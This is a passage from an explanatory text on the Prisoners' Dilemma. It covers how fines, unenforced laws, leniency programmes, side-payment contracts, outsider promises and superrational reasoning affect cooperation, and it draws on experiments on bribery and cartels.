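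A less flattering explanation is that many participants do not understand what they are giving up. Andreozzi reviews evidence from games in which people contribute to a common fund. In studies that asked participants what they would give if they knew what others had given, over half matched the others' contributions and around 30% gave nothing regardless. Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016) asked some participants the same question when the other players were computers contributing at random. A large share still matched the contributions, although no person could benefit. When Andreozzi and colleagues (2020) repeated the question in every round, most participants matched others' contributions at first, but by the tenth round about 60% counted as purely selfish.

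Learning does not fully explain why cooperation collapses. When experimenters put people into new groups after a collapse, many start contributing again, as if they had forgotten what they learned. Andreozzi suggests that these early contributions cost too little to teach people much. People would also start contributing again if they were willing to cooperate with anyone who hasn't yet let them down.

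Binmore's explanation is that people bring habits from repeated dealings into the laboratory. Bicchieri also thinks people often follow norms automatically, when something in a situation reminds them of one. Habit could therefore keep a prisoner silent even if she cared only about her own sentence and her payoffs hadn't changed. A participant in an experiment may lose the habit after ten rounds, but a prisoner who faces the prosecutor only once has no chance to unlearn it. The dominance argument doesn't apply to a prisoner who acts from habit, because it assumes that she chooses the move with the higher payoff.

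## A law against confessing, with and without enforcement

Unlike a norm, a law can change the prison sentences. Suppose that anyone in Tanya and Cinque's city who confesses must pay a fine, F, measured in the same units as the other payoffs, and that the fine is always enforced. Governments rarely forbid confession, but criminal gangs often do, and their penalties tend to be harsher.

A player who confesses alone now gets T − F, and if both confess, each gets P − F. The payoffs from silence stay the same, so a selfish player's gain from confessing is

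*p*(T − R) + (1 − *p*)(P − S) − F

Silence strictly dominates confession if the fine F is larger than both T − R and P − S. In the running example these are 2 and 1, so any fine above 2 is enough. With a fine of 2.5, a player whose partner stays silent gets 2.5 by confessing and 3 by staying silent. A player whose partner confesses gets −1.5 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. Both players therefore stay silent, each gets 3, and nobody pays the fine.

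If confessors are only sometimes fined, a player who cares only about the average payoff will weigh the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If that chance is one in four, the fine in the running example would have to be above 8 to deter confession.

### When the fine is too small

A fine of 1.5 falls between the two differences. Confessing alone now brings 3.5, which is more than the 3 from mutual silence, but if both confess, each gets −0.5, which is less than the 0 from staying silent alone. If Tanya thinks Cinque will stay silent with probability *p*, her expected gain from confessing is *p* − 0.5, so she confesses only if she thinks he is more likely than not to stay silent. Game theorists call this game *chicken*, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants to keep going only if the other swerves. If neither player chooses at random, the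 equilibria are the two outcomes in which one confesses and the other doesn't.

Tanya and Cinque do worse here if they trust each other. If each is sure the other will stay silent, both confess and get −0.5, less than the 1 they would have got with no fine. If each expects the other to confess, both stay silent and get 3.

The same fine has the opposite effect in a dilemma where T, R, P and S are 4, 3, 2 and 0. The temptation, T − R, is 1, and the risk, P − S, is 2. A fine of 1.5 removes the temptation but not the risk, so the gain from confessing becomes 0.5 − *p*. The players are now in an assurance game, and each stays silent if *p* is above one half. Trust therefore helps the players when a fine removes only the temptation and hurts them when it removes only the risk.

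### Ink on paper

All this assumes that somebody collects the fine. The economist Kaushik Basu's *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018) gives the example of a German driver who did 120 kilometres an hour on the autobahn in 1970, when it had no speed limit, and 100 in 1973, after the government imposed one because of the oil crisis. The usual explanation is that the law added a penalty for driving fast. But if the police, the courts and everyone else had carried on as before, driving at 120 would have had the same consequences for the driver as in 1970.

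*Laws and Authority* (Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite, 2016) makes the same argument about the Prisoners' Dilemma itself. The prisoners' payoffs depend on what judges and jailers do, although neither appears in the table. A judge can order someone to prison whatever the law is, and a jailer can obey or refuse. The paper describes a "Game of Life" that includes everybody and every possible action. Passing a law doesn't change what anyone can physically do in this game, or what would happen if they did it. If the law also gives nobody new information and people care only about physical outcomes, the game has the same Nash equilibria before and after the law is passed, and in that sense the law is cheap talk.

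They allow one exception, where a law changes people's utilities because it might make them feel guilty about breaking it. This is the same kind of effect as Bicchieri's sensitivity to a norm, and it cannot change what a selfish player does.

History supports this argument with examples of enforcement without law and of law without enforcement. Mailath and colleagues point out that people in California went on applying Mexican law long after the United States took the territory. Connecticut banned the sale and use of contraceptives for many years, but shops sold them openly. During the Second World War, American officials and courts took the property of Japanese Americans and imprisoned them, although the constitution guaranteed due process. In each case, people's behaviour depended on what they expected officials to do.

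A Mafia don's order to kill an informer works the same way. The don may be too frail to hurt anyone himself. The man he picks would rather not do it, but he expects other members to kill him if he refuses, and they fear what their colleagues would do to them if they let him live. Although the order is only words, members obey it because each uses it to predict what the others will do.

### Basu's officer

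To make the point, Basu starts with a Prisoners' Dilemma in which T, R, P and S are 8, 7, 2 and 1. The cooperative move is A and the uncooperative one is B. The temptation and the risk are both 1, so a fine of 2 on anyone who plays B makes A dominant. He then adds a police officer, who chooses between L, which leaves the citizens' payoffs alone, and R, which imposes the fine. (This R is a move, not the reward for mutual silence.) All three choose at the same time. In each cell, the officer's payoff comes last.

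| Citizens' moves | Officer ignores B (L) | Officer fines B (R) |
|---|---|---|
| **A, A** | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 1 |
| **A, B** | 1, 8, 2 | 1, 6, 1 |
| **B, A** | 8, 1, 2 | 6, 1, 1 |
| **B, B** | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

If both citizens play A and the officer plays R, a citizen who switched to B would get 6 instead of 7, and an officer who switched to L would get 0 instead of 1, so (A, A, R) is an equilibrium. If both citizens play B and the officer plays L, a citizen who switched to A or an officer who switched to R would get 1 instead of 2, so (B, B, L) is also an equilibrium. In each of the other six combinations, at least one player would gain by switching.

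A law banning B does not change the payoffs in the table. It can still change behavior if it leads everyone to expect (A, A, R) instead of (B, B, L), just as Schelling's travellers each expected the other to go to Grand Central. A law that called for both citizens to play A and the officer to play L would fail because that combination is not an equilibrium.

Each citizen's choice depends more on what he expects of the officer than on what he expects of the other citizen. Whatever the other citizen does, playing B instead of A gains him 1 if the officer ignores it and loses him 1 if the officer imposes the fine. A selfish citizen therefore plays A if he thinks a fine is more likely than not. The officer does better with R only if he thinks the chance that both citizens will play A is above one half. So to play A, each citizen has to expect the officer to expect obedience, and this is the kind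 of belief about beliefs that did not help Tanya and Cinque in their separate cells.

This doesn't contradict the dominance argument, because B no longer dominates A once the citizens might face an officer who plays R. But whether "only payoffs can alter play" holds depends on whether a theorist counts the officer as a player. The law changes the payoffs in a game between the two citizens alone, but when the game includes the officer, the payoffs stay the same and the law changes what people expect. In *Prelude to Political Economy*, Basu (2003) concluded that social norms can do whatever the law does for an economy, since both are sets of beliefs.

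### The officer who moves last

Real police officers usually learn of an offence before deciding how to respond. If Basu's officer sees the citizens' moves first, he plays R when both have played A, because R gives him 1 and L gives him 0. If either has played B, he plays L, which gives him 2 rather than 1, so he is strict only when there is nobody to fine. The citizens can work this out, so they are back in the original dilemma, and both play B. If he threatened to play R whatever they did and they believed him, they would obey, but a selfish officer would not carry out the threat.

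Having the officer announce his move first doesn't help either. If he visibly committed to R, both citizens would play A and he would get 1. Committing to L gets him 2, so he chooses L. These three players can cooperate only when neither the officer nor the citizens can see the other side's move before choosing.

Odorović (2020), in a review of Basu's book, asks why the officer would enforce the law if doing so leaves him worse off. If he fears punishment by a superior, that penalty should appear in the table. She also doubts that a superior would punish an officer for ignoring a speeding driver if no law limited speed. If she is right, the law does change the payoffs.

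She is right about the table. Basu explains in *Conventions, Morals and Strategy* that traffic police punish drivers because they fear their own boss, but the officer in his game has no boss. If a boss made the officer lose 1.5 for ignoring a B, the officer would get 0.5 from L and 1 from R, so he would impose the fine even when he moved last, and both citizens would play A. But then the boss needs a reason to punish the officer. If a chain of supervisors had a known last member who gained nothing by punishing anyone, it would unravel from the end, like a repeated game with a known last round.

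Her other objection seems weaker. Officials could in principle punish each other for ignoring a rule that no legislature had passed, as Mailath and colleagues illustrate with a tax of 12.27% of income. If tax collectors, judges and jailers all acted as though such a law existed, and dismissed or jailed any colleague who didn't, everyone would pay the tax. But it is hard to imagine them all settling on 12.27% without a legislature, whose job is presumably to set such a figure. Closing the chain of enforcement this way also requires officials to keep dealing with one another, even if the prisoners meet only once.

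### Laws that carry information

People can also learn something new from a law. In another example from Mailath and colleagues, speeding saves a driver inconvenience worth 1, but costs 2*x* on average in fines, where *x* is the proportion of drivers who obey the limit. The police are more likely to catch a speeder when few others are speeding. A driver should obey if more than half of the others will, so there are two equilibria in which everyone does the same thing, one where all obey and one where all speed.

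Now suppose some drivers are reckless and will speed regardless. There is a one-in-four chance that only a third of drivers are reckless, and otherwise two thirds are. A prudent driver, who knows only his or her own character, should put the chance that only a third are reckless at two in five. If all the other prudent drivers obeyed, this driver would still gain 1/15 on average by speeding, so everyone speeds. A court that knows the true proportion can do better by announcing a limit only when most drivers are prudent, because prudent drivers who trust the court will then obey.

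The court may be tempted to announce a limit in the worse case too. If safe roads are valuable enough, the prudent drivers would all be better off if they all obeyed, but each would gain by speeding, so they are in a many-player Prisoners' Dilemma. They might obey anyway, because they would take the announcement as a sign that most drivers were prudent. This false belief would lead them to cooperate in a real dilemma, because they would be wrong about how many others would obey and therefore about their own chance of a fine. Nobody could fool Tanya and Cinque in this way, because they know their own payoffs. The court could also do this only once, since the drivers would see how many people had ignored the limit and stop believing the court.

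### A test in Kosovo

Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2021), in *Republic of Beliefs*, tested Basu's idea on 288 students in Pristina, where surveys had found that people regarded the judiciary as the country's most corrupt institution. They used a bribery game, not a Prisoners' Dilemma. An official owes a citizen a service and can provide it, which gives both players 500, or demand a bribe of 10 to 200. The citizen can refuse at great cost, pay quietly, or pay and report the official. The authorities discover 5% of bribes paid quietly and 40% of those reported.

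In one version, both players were fined if the bribe was discovered, so a selfish citizen would pay it and not report it. In another, the citizen had immunity and got the bribe back if the authorities discovered it. A selfish citizen would then report the bribe, and a selfish official who expected this would not demand one. Officials did demand bribes less often in this version, and citizens reported more, with both differences statistically significant.

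A third version kept the immunity but added a judge. The official could offer the judge a share of the bribe, and the judge could cut the chance of discovery after a report from 40% to 20%. The judge kept the money either way and so had no financial reason to prefer either decision. Honest and corrupt judging were both possible in equilibrium. With the judge present, officials demanded bribes about as often as when both sides faced fines, and citizens reported less than they had under immunity alone.

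Dasgupta and Radoniqi conclude that an anti-corruption law fails when people don't expect officials to uphold it. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of beliefs very well. The researchers didn't ask participants what they expected the judge to do, and had no comparison group from a country where people trust judges. Each version also had only about 30 officials.

A selfish citizen who has paid a bribe of 200 should report it whatever he or she thinks of the judge, yet fewer did. Keeping quiet brings an expected 260, while reporting brings 330 if no judge can interfere and 290 even if the judge is certain to favour the official. Perhaps citizens thought reporting was futile, or misjudged the odds. An official who is sure that the citizen will report gains from demanding 200 and passing on 20 only if the chance of a favour from the judge is above 11 in 12. Doing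 so brings the official 510 on average if the judge grants the favour and 390 otherwise, compared with 500 for demanding nothing. The officials may have correctly expected more citizens to keep quiet.

### Amnesty for the first to confess

Some competition authorities deliberately create a prisoners' dilemma to get suspects to confess. Firms in a cartel secretly agree to keep their prices high. Under a *leniency* policy, the first firm to report the cartel escapes the fine. LSE's *The Amartya Sen Lecture* (2015), a report on a talk by Basu, describes how Japan introduced such a programme to deal with collusion among construction companies. Sceptics, it says, were surprised when the number of companies reporting rose year after year.

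Suppose two firms have already fixed their prices and each must decide once whether to report. The fine is F, and the authority has a probability *α* of discovering the cartel without their help. A lone reporter pays nothing and the other firm pays F. If both report, either is equally likely to have been first, so each pays F/2 on average. If neither reports, each pays *α*F on average. The payoffs are therefore:

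- T = 0
- R = −*α*F
- P = −F/2
- S = −F

This is a true Prisoners' Dilemma if *α* is above zero and below one half. With a fine of 1,000 and a 2% chance of discovery, a firm saves 20 by reporting if it is certain its partner will keep quiet, and 500 if it expects its partner to report. If *α* is zero, T equals R and the dilemma is only weak. A firm that is certain its partner will keep quiet then gains nothing by reporting, but any doubt makes reporting worthwhile.

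Real cartels, however, hope to keep making money. *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2011) included the prospect of future profit in an experiment with 256 students in Rome. Pairs of students acted as competing firms, and after each round they had an 85% chance of playing another together. In every round they could illegally discuss prices before setting them. If both charged the competitive price of 3, each earned 100, and if both charged 9, each earned 180. A player who secretly undercut a price of 9 by charging 7 earned 296 and left the partner with 20. Players could report the cartel before their partner discovered the price cut.

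In the sessions with leniency, a fine of 1,000 and a 2% chance of discovery, two players who both stuck to a price of 9 could each expect about 1,080 over the life of the pairing, after fines. A player who undercut and reported a partner who kept to the agreement got 296 at once and, if the two competed from then on, 100 in each later round, or about 863 in total. The betrayed partner lost about 413. If both undercut and reported, each got about 238. R was now larger than T, so the students were in an assurance game, and sticking to the agreement was worthwhile only for a player who thought the partner at least 75% likely to do the same. Collusion was an equilibrium in every version of the experiment.

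Collusion requires more trust under leniency, because a traitor can also make the partner pay the full fine. Without leniency, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 31% at every level of fine. The table compares the trust required with how often players tried to form a cartel, using the differences that Bigoni and colleagues report.

| Fine | Chance of discovery | Trust needed with leniency | Attempts without leniency | Attempts with leniency |
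|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 50% | 59% | 34% |
| 1,000 | None | 66% | 54% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 75% | 38% | 25% |

Players tried to form cartels less often under leniency in every row, and attempts became rarer as the required trust rose, although the difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant. In the middle row, the authority never discovered a cartel on its own, so players who trusted each other had no reason to fear the fine, yet only 28% of decisions were to try to form a cartel. This caution made sense, because all 20 players who undercut an agreed price in those sessions also secretly reported their partner.

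Trust doesn't explain all the differences in the table, because attempts varied a good deal without leniency even though the trust needed was always the same. With the low fine, preventing players from reporting at all reduced attempts from 59% to 32%. Some players had apparently been counting on reports to punish cheats, even though the person reporting also had to pay. A small fine can therefore help criminals keep their promises to one another.

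The mere existence of a fine also seems to have discouraged cartels. In sessions without fines, players tried to form a cartel in roughly three quarters of decisions. With a fine of 1,000, no leniency and no chance of discovery, they did so in 54%, although the theory predicted no drop. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that calling cartels illegal may have put people off, since the instructions for the sessions without fines did not call them that. If so, the prohibition changed behaviour without enforcement, though players could still incur the fine by reporting the cartel, and a few did.

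The cartels that form under leniency can be unusually strong, perhaps because only people who trust each other are willing to start one. When players had talked, prices averaged 7.9 under leniency with no chance of discovery, compared with 4.9 in the sessions without fines. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008), which reports a companion experiment, found that leniency deterred cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. Prices fell to the competitive level only when the experimenters gave players who reported a reward as well as immunity, as Tucker's prosecutor had done.

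## Players who pay each other to stay silent

Tanya and Cinque both lose when both confess, so they have a reason to change the payoffs themselves instead of waiting for a legislature to do it. In 1994 the economist Hal Varian described a way to do so, called the *compensation mechanism*. Before they play, each player names a sum to pay the other for staying silent. Both offers are binding, and both players know them when they choose their moves. The payoffs have to be in money or something else that one player can hand to the other, so the mechanism doesn't work with years in prison.

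### Buying silence

Let H be the sum that Cinque offers Tanya. She receives it whenever she stays silent, so her gain from confessing falls by H, just as it would if she faced a fine of that size:

*p*(T − R) + (1 − *p*)(P − S) − H

Her own offer to Cinque does not appear in the formula, because she owes it if he stays silent, whatever she does herself.

In the running example, any offer above 2 makes silence dominant for the player who receives it. If each offers 2.1, the payoffs are as follows, with Tanya's first:

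| | Cinque stays silent | Cinque confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanya stays silent** | 3, 3 | 2.1, 2.9 |
| **Tanya confesses** | 2.9, 2.1 | 1, 1 |

Both stay silent, the two payments cancel, and each ends with 3. Neither needs to trust the other to stay silent.

Tanya does worse if she tries to collect Cinque's 2.1 without offering anything herself. He then has his usual reason to confess, while his offer still makes silence her best move. She stays silent while he confesses, and gets 2.1 instead of 3.

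Two selfish players would not leave the game without payments either, because each gains by paying for the other's silence even when the other offers nothing. If Cinque offers nothing, Tanya can offer him 2.1, which is enough to keep him silent, and then confess. She gets 2.9 and he gets 2.1, whereas each would get 1 without the offer.

Tanya will pay no more than she needs to keep Cinque silent. If both offer 2.1 and Tanya cuts her offer to 2.05, Cinque still stays silent and she gains 0.05. The cuts stop at 2, where a player whose partner stays silent does equally well by confessing or staying silent. When players can name any sum, 2 each is the only pair of offers that leads to mutual silence in equilibrium. If money comes in coins, offers one coin higher can also do so, provided each player expects the other to confess when both moves give the same payoff.

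### Experiments with binding offers

In 1999 James Andreoni and Varian published the first experimental test of the mechanism in a Prisoners' Dilemma. T, R, P and S were 9, 6, 3 and 0 for one player and 11, 7, 4 and 0 for the other. The first player had to offer at least 4, and the second at least 3, to make the other willing to cooperate. If each offered one unit more than that, a player earned 1 more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other did. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005) reports that the cooperation rate was 26% without offers and about 50% with them. That is a large increase, but theory predicts that everyone will cooperate.

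Charness and his co-authors set a harder test, using three games in which the risk of cooperating alone (P − S) was larger than the temptation (T − R). Offers larger than the temptation but smaller than the risk leave the players in an assurance game, as a fine of that size would. They ran nine sessions of 16 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each student played 25 rounds for payoffs in cents, with a new random partner and role each time. In six sessions, both players first made a binding offer in whole cents. The other three sessions had no offers.

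When a pair's offers made mutual cooperation an equilibrium, the average offer was 13 or 14 cents. The last column of the table gives the trust, calculated from the gain formula, that each player would need to cooperate if both offered 13 cents.

| Game | Cooperation without offers | Cooperation with offers | Trust needed by each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 53.9% | 88% and 38% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 68.1% | 38% and 38% |
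| 3 | 10.8% | 42.9% | 69% and 75% |

Offers of payment roughly quadrupled cooperation in Games 2 and 3 and more than tripled it in Game 1. They helped most in Game 2, where players who used them had the least need to trust each other.

Other details suggest that the students responded to the altered payoffs. Charness and colleagues found that players cooperated more when they were offered more. The size of a player's own offer had no significant effect on that player's choice, which fits its absence from the formula. It could still have had an indirect effect, since a player who has made a generous offer has more reason to expect the other to cooperate. When an offer only just matched the temptation, leaving its recipient indifferent, cooperation was 18 to 38 percentage points lower than when both offers were above that level.

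Selfishness does not fully explain when players cooperated. In Game 1, when the offers were large enough to support cooperation in equilibrium, both players cooperated in 77% of pairs who made identical offers. The rate was 52% when the offers brought the two players' final payoffs closer together, and 40% when they pushed them further apart. A selfish player has no reason to care whether the offers match, but identical offers might make each player more confident that the other understands the situation, which is useful in an assurance game.

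The experiment was not quite one-shot. The computer matched students at random within fixed groups of four, so each student met the same three people about eight times. The students knew that the matching was random, but not that the groups were fixed. Because they were anonymous, they could hardly have rewarded or punished anyone in particular. The sessions without offers used the same matching, so it does not explain the difference between the sessions with and without offers.

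### When players can write any contract

The compensation mechanism lets players promise payment only for the other player's silence, but real contracts can include other promises. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2002) let players promise payments that depend on any combination of moves, including their own. They found that two selfish players may still fail to reach the best outcome, even with full information, costless contracts and perfect enforcement.

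Suppose Cinque has offered Tanya 2.1 to stay silent. Instead of matching his offer, she promises to return the 2.1 if she stays silent, and to pay him 1.1 if she confesses and he stays silent. Returning the money cancels his offer, so confessing is again dominant for her. Cinque can see that she will confess, and that he will get 1 if he confesses too and 1.1 if he stays silent, so he stays silent. Tanya ends with 3.9 instead of the 3 she would have got by matching his offer, and the pair's total falls from 6 to 5.

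Jackson and Wilkie's condition uses what they call a player's *solo payoff*. This is the most that a player could count on, or come as close to as they like, if only that player could write contracts. In the running example it is 4, since Tanya can buy Cinque's silence for a little over P − S = 1 and then collect 5 by confessing. When both can write contracts, either can cancel the other's promises and put the solo contract in their place. So two players can settle on an outcome only if it gives each of them at least their solo payoff. Here that would take a total of 8, and no pair of moves produces more than 6. Neither mutual silence nor anything else is stable if the players choose their contracts with certainty, so they would have to choose them at random. (The exact condition is slightly stricter, because it also takes account of the promises needed to support the outcome in the first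 place.)

When two players have the same payoffs, one who buys the other's silence and then confesses keeps T − (P − S), the solo payoff. This is more than R whenever the temptation, T − R, is larger than the risk, P − S. Players who can contract freely can therefore sustain mutual silence only if the temptation is no larger than the risk. In one of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, T, R, P and S are 4, 3, 1 and 0. The temptation and the risk are both 1, the solo payoff is 3, and the players can sustain mutual silence. In another example, the payoffs are 4, 2, 0 and −1. The solo payoff is again 3, but mutual silence gives each player only 2, so the players cannot sustain it.

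This is consistent with Varian, whose mechanism succeeds because it rules out contracts like Tanya's. But someone has to rule them out, and the difference in wording can look harmless. Jackson and Wilkie point out that a donor who promises to match all contributions, rather than only other people's, has also made a promise about the donor's own contributions.

Jackson and Wilkie suggest adding a third person, who needs no move in the game. Suppose Tanya promises to pay 10 each to Cinque and a bystander if she confesses. To cancel her penalty, Cinque would have to promise her 20, but he would receive only 10. Without the bystander, he could return the 10 at no net cost. Jackson and Wilkie show that this added cost is enough to make mutual silence an equilibrium outcome. Their result considers only players who act alone. If the bystander works with Cinque, they can undo Tanya's commitment together.

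### Small steps and penalties

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) spreads the contracting over several rounds instead of adding a third person. The scheme applies to games with any number of players, including two. In each round, each player can make binding pledges, up to a small limit, to pay the others or to destroy money. The players then see the new payoffs and continue to another round only if all agree. Otherwise they play the game as it stands.

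In the running example, each player could pledge in every round to destroy another 0.1 of their own payoff if they confess while the other stays silent. After 21 rounds, a lone confessor would keep only 2.9, so a player who expects the other to stay silent would stay silent too. If either player departs from the plan, the other stops pledging and both confess. Tanya's trick fails here because it requires her to promise 1.1 for a single combination of moves, and she can add only 0.1 before Cinque stops. Mutual confession remains an equilibrium after every round, so a player who cheats would get about 1 instead of the 3 from carrying on.

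The same feature is also a weakness, because the players could end the pledging at once and both confess. Even after the last round, they are in an assurance game. Geffner and colleagues acknowledge that players may not reach a good outcome even if it is an equilibrium, but argue that people tend to avoid a worse outcome when they agree on which is better.

A simpler proposal replaces payments with penalties. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) gives an example in which two suspects serve five years each if both confess and one year each if neither does. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. Before the interrogation, they sign a contract that adds six years to the sentence of anyone who confesses. A suspect whose partner stays silent now serves six years if he confesses and one if he doesn't. If his partner confesses, he serves eleven years if he also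 confesses and ten if he doesn't. Silence gives him the shorter sentence in both cases, so both suspects stay silent and neither serves the extra years. The penalty works like the fine for confessing discussed earlier, except that the players agree to it themselves.

The contract has to be void unless both sign. If signing bound Tanya even when Cinque refused, she would stay silent while he confessed, and she would get 0 instead of the 1 she gets without a contract. If the contract takes effect only when both sign, Tanya gets 3 instead of 1 by signing if Cinque also signs, and signing changes nothing if he refuses. Fligler calls signing strictly dominant, but it isn't in the sense used here, because Tanya does no better by signing when Cinque refuses. Like Narahari's binding contract, the contract gives selfish players an extra move they have good reason to use.

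### An outsider's promise

Someone outside the game, such as an accomplice the police have not caught, may also want the prisoners to stay silent. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) consider an outsider who cannot fine the players, forbid any move or change the rules. He can only promise them payments that depend on what they both do, and they know he keeps his promises.

The aim is to make the desired move at least as good as any other in every case, and better in some, while paying as little as possible. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the cost of securing an outcome is the sum of what each player could gain by being the only one to deviate from it. For mutual silence this is 2(T − R), or 4 in the running example. The accomplice promises each prisoner 2 if both stay silent and, say, 1.1 to one who stays silent alone. A prisoner then gets 5 from either move if his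 partner stays silent, and if his partner confesses, he gets 1.1 from silence and 1 from confession. Both stay silent, so the accomplice never has to pay the 1.1 and pays 4 in total, or slightly more if he wants silence to be strictly better in both cases.

Keeping only Cinque silent would be much cheaper. Tanya will confess anyway, so the accomplice needs to pay Cinque only P − S = 1 for staying silent. He also has to promise Cinque at least 2 for staying silent if Tanya does too, but he won't have to pay it.

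The cost is zero only if the desired outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt described earlier, hunting stag together brings each hunter 4 and hunting hare brings 3. If an outsider promises 4 to any hunter who goes after the stag and is left alone, hunting stag brings 4 whatever the partner does, so both hunt stag and the outsider pays nothing. Monderer and Tennenholtz give a similar example with two computer users who would each do better if they used different servers, one fast and one slow. An outsider promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast server and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. The first then always does better on the fast server and the second on the slow one, so they choose different servers and the outsider owes neither of them anything.

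An outsider whom both hunters believe can therefore make up for their lack of trust in each other without paying them anything. In a Prisoners' Dilemma, each player would defect even if sure that the other would cooperate, so the outsider has to pay each of them the full amount they would gain by defecting.

### Who makes them pay

All these schemes depend on people paying what they have promised. Suppose Tanya and Cinque promise each other 2.1, but payment after the game is voluntary. A selfish player who has already benefited from the other's silence gains nothing by paying for it. Each can foresee this, so the offers are cheap talk, like the promises on television, and the gain from confessing is again 1 + *p*.

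Enforcement matters because the two payments cancel only if both players stay silent. A player who confesses while the other stays silent owes 2.1 and receives nothing, which reduces the payoff from betrayal from 5 to 2.9. If the players are sure that a court would collect this debt, they both stay silent and the court never has to collect it.

Casari and Cason, economists at Purdue University, compared voluntary and enforceable payments in a laboratory experiment about effort. The stronger players could offer others a bonus for high effort, and most often offered one that would split the gains equally. When payment was voluntary, they paid it only about a quarter of the time. Enforceable contracts made the most efficient outcome more than three times as common as in the baseline. The voluntary offers still helped people coordinate their effort.

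Tanya would have to offer Cinque more if he thought she might not pay, just as a fine has to be larger if the authorities only sometimes collect it. If he knew she was selfish, no offer would be large enough.

The usual solution is for the players to hand over the money before they choose. Each could deposit 2.1 with an escrow agent. The agent would give Tanya's deposit to Cinque if he stayed silent and return it to her if he confessed. Cinque's deposit would likewise go to Tanya if she stayed silent and back to him if she confessed. Charness and colleagues note that escrow accounts and performance bonds are standard in property sales and construction, and that partners in a joint venture could use them to reward each other's effort. They also warn that firms could use such payments to collude, and advise legislators to make sure such contracts are illegal.

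Two bank robbers would have trouble finding an escrow agent. No court would enforce a contract to keep evidence from a prosecutor, so they would have to leave their deposits with another criminal. That criminal would hold 4.2 of their money and, like Basu's police officer, would need his own reason to do his job.

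## Two players who reason alike

Suppose Cinque is an exact replica of Tanya, equally selfish, and hears the same offer in an identical cell. He will make the same decision she does, so either both stay silent and get 3 each, or both confess and get 1 each. A selfish Tanya would rather have 3, so it seems she should stay silent, even though nobody has fined her, paid her or changed her feelings about Cinque.

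Some versions of the argument assume only that both players are rational, not that they are replicas. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport suggested in 1966 that rational players would make the same move because they face the same situation. In *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, Sasidevan and Sinha (2015) think this may be the earliest statement of the idea. The philosopher Lawrence Davis defended a similar argument in 1977.

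The best-known version comes from the cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, who compares the dilemma to an arithmetic problem. Two students who divide 507 by 13 correctly will both get 39, although neither influences the other. If the dilemma also has one correct answer, all perfectly rational players will find it and make the same move. Each can therefore choose the move that would be better for her if everybody made it, which is to stay silent. Hofstadter calls players *superrational* if they reason this way and rely on one another to do so.

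Superrational players could also choose at random. If both stay silent with the same probability *x*, each expects 1 + 3*x* − *x*² in the running example. This rises from 1 to 3 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, so they should stay silent for certain. Sasidevan and Sinha show that when S is zero, superrational players should cooperate for certain as long as T is no more than twice R. With Narahari's payoffs of 6, 2, 1 and 0, T is 6 and R is only 2, so each player should cooperate with probability 2/3.

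Hofstadter put the dilemma to 20 friends for a magazine column in June 1983, using the payoffs of the running example in dollars. Each friend made a single choice, which counted against all 19 others. If all had cooperated, each would have won $57, and if all had defected, $19. Fourteen defected and won $43 each, while the six who cooperated won $15 each. Not all of the six had followed his reasoning, since one had tossed a coin and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector.

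Scott Buresh, one of the defectors, felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time. He assumed that he was typical and correctly predicted six or seven cooperators. He then worked out that he would earn more by defecting against that number of cooperators, as he would have against any other number. Hofstadter thinks Buresh should also have considered that the others would make the same calculation.

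### How alike the players must be

Real prisoners are not replicas. Let *q* be the probability that Cinque's choice matches Tanya's, whichever move she makes. Her expected payoffs are then:

- Silence: *q*R + (1 − *q*)S
- Confession: *q*P + (1 − *q*)T

In the argument by cases, the probability that Cinque stays silent was the same for both of Tanya's moves. Here it is *q* if she stays silent and 1 − *q* if she confesses. Silence has at least as high an expected payoff when

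*q* ≥ (T − S)/(T − S + R − P)

In the running example the threshold is 5/7, or about 71%. If *q* is 0.9, Tanya expects 2.7 from silence and 1.4 from confession. Collins (2022) also gets 71% in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, where the prisoners serve one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner serves no time and the other serves ten years. The threshold is always above one half, because T − S is larger than R − P. It is 3/4 for Bill and Rose's caps and 6/7 for Narahari's payoffs.

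A high chance that two players will choose alike can give one of them a reason to stay silent only if her own choice is evidence of the other's. In *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, Badici (2023) discusses an example by J. Howard Sobel in which a player is nearly certain of her own move and, on separate grounds, nearly certain that the other player will make the same one. Suppose Tanya is 99% sure that she will confess and 99% sure that Cinque will, whatever she does. Their choices will match with a probability of about 98%. But if she stayed silent, the chance of his silence would still be only 1%, so her expected payoff is 0.03 from silence and 1.04 from confession.

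Suppose instead that there is a chance *s* that Cinque thinks exactly as Tanya does, and that otherwise he will stay silent with probability *u* whatever she does. In the running example, silence has at least as high an expected payoff when

*s* ≥ (1 + *u*)/(3 + *u*)

If Tanya is sure that Cinque would confess if he thought differently from her, she needs only a one-in-three chance that he thinks as she does to justify staying silent. If she is sure that he would stay silent even if he thought differently, she needs a one-in-two chance. So trusting him to stay silent still makes confession more attractive, even in this argument for silence. Tanya also has to guess how alike they are, whereas some computer programs can check.

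### Evidence without influence

Tanya's silence may be evidence that Cinque will also stay silent, but it does not cause him to. The argument by cases therefore applies even if he is a perfect replica of her.

Two theories of rational choice disagree about which probabilities she should use. Under *evidential decision theory*, she weights each payoff by the probability of Cinque's move given her own, as in the formulas with *q*. Under *causal decision theory*, she uses the probability that he would stay silent if she did and the probability that he would stay silent if she confessed. Since she cannot affect him, both equal *p*, and her gain from confessing is 1 + *p*.

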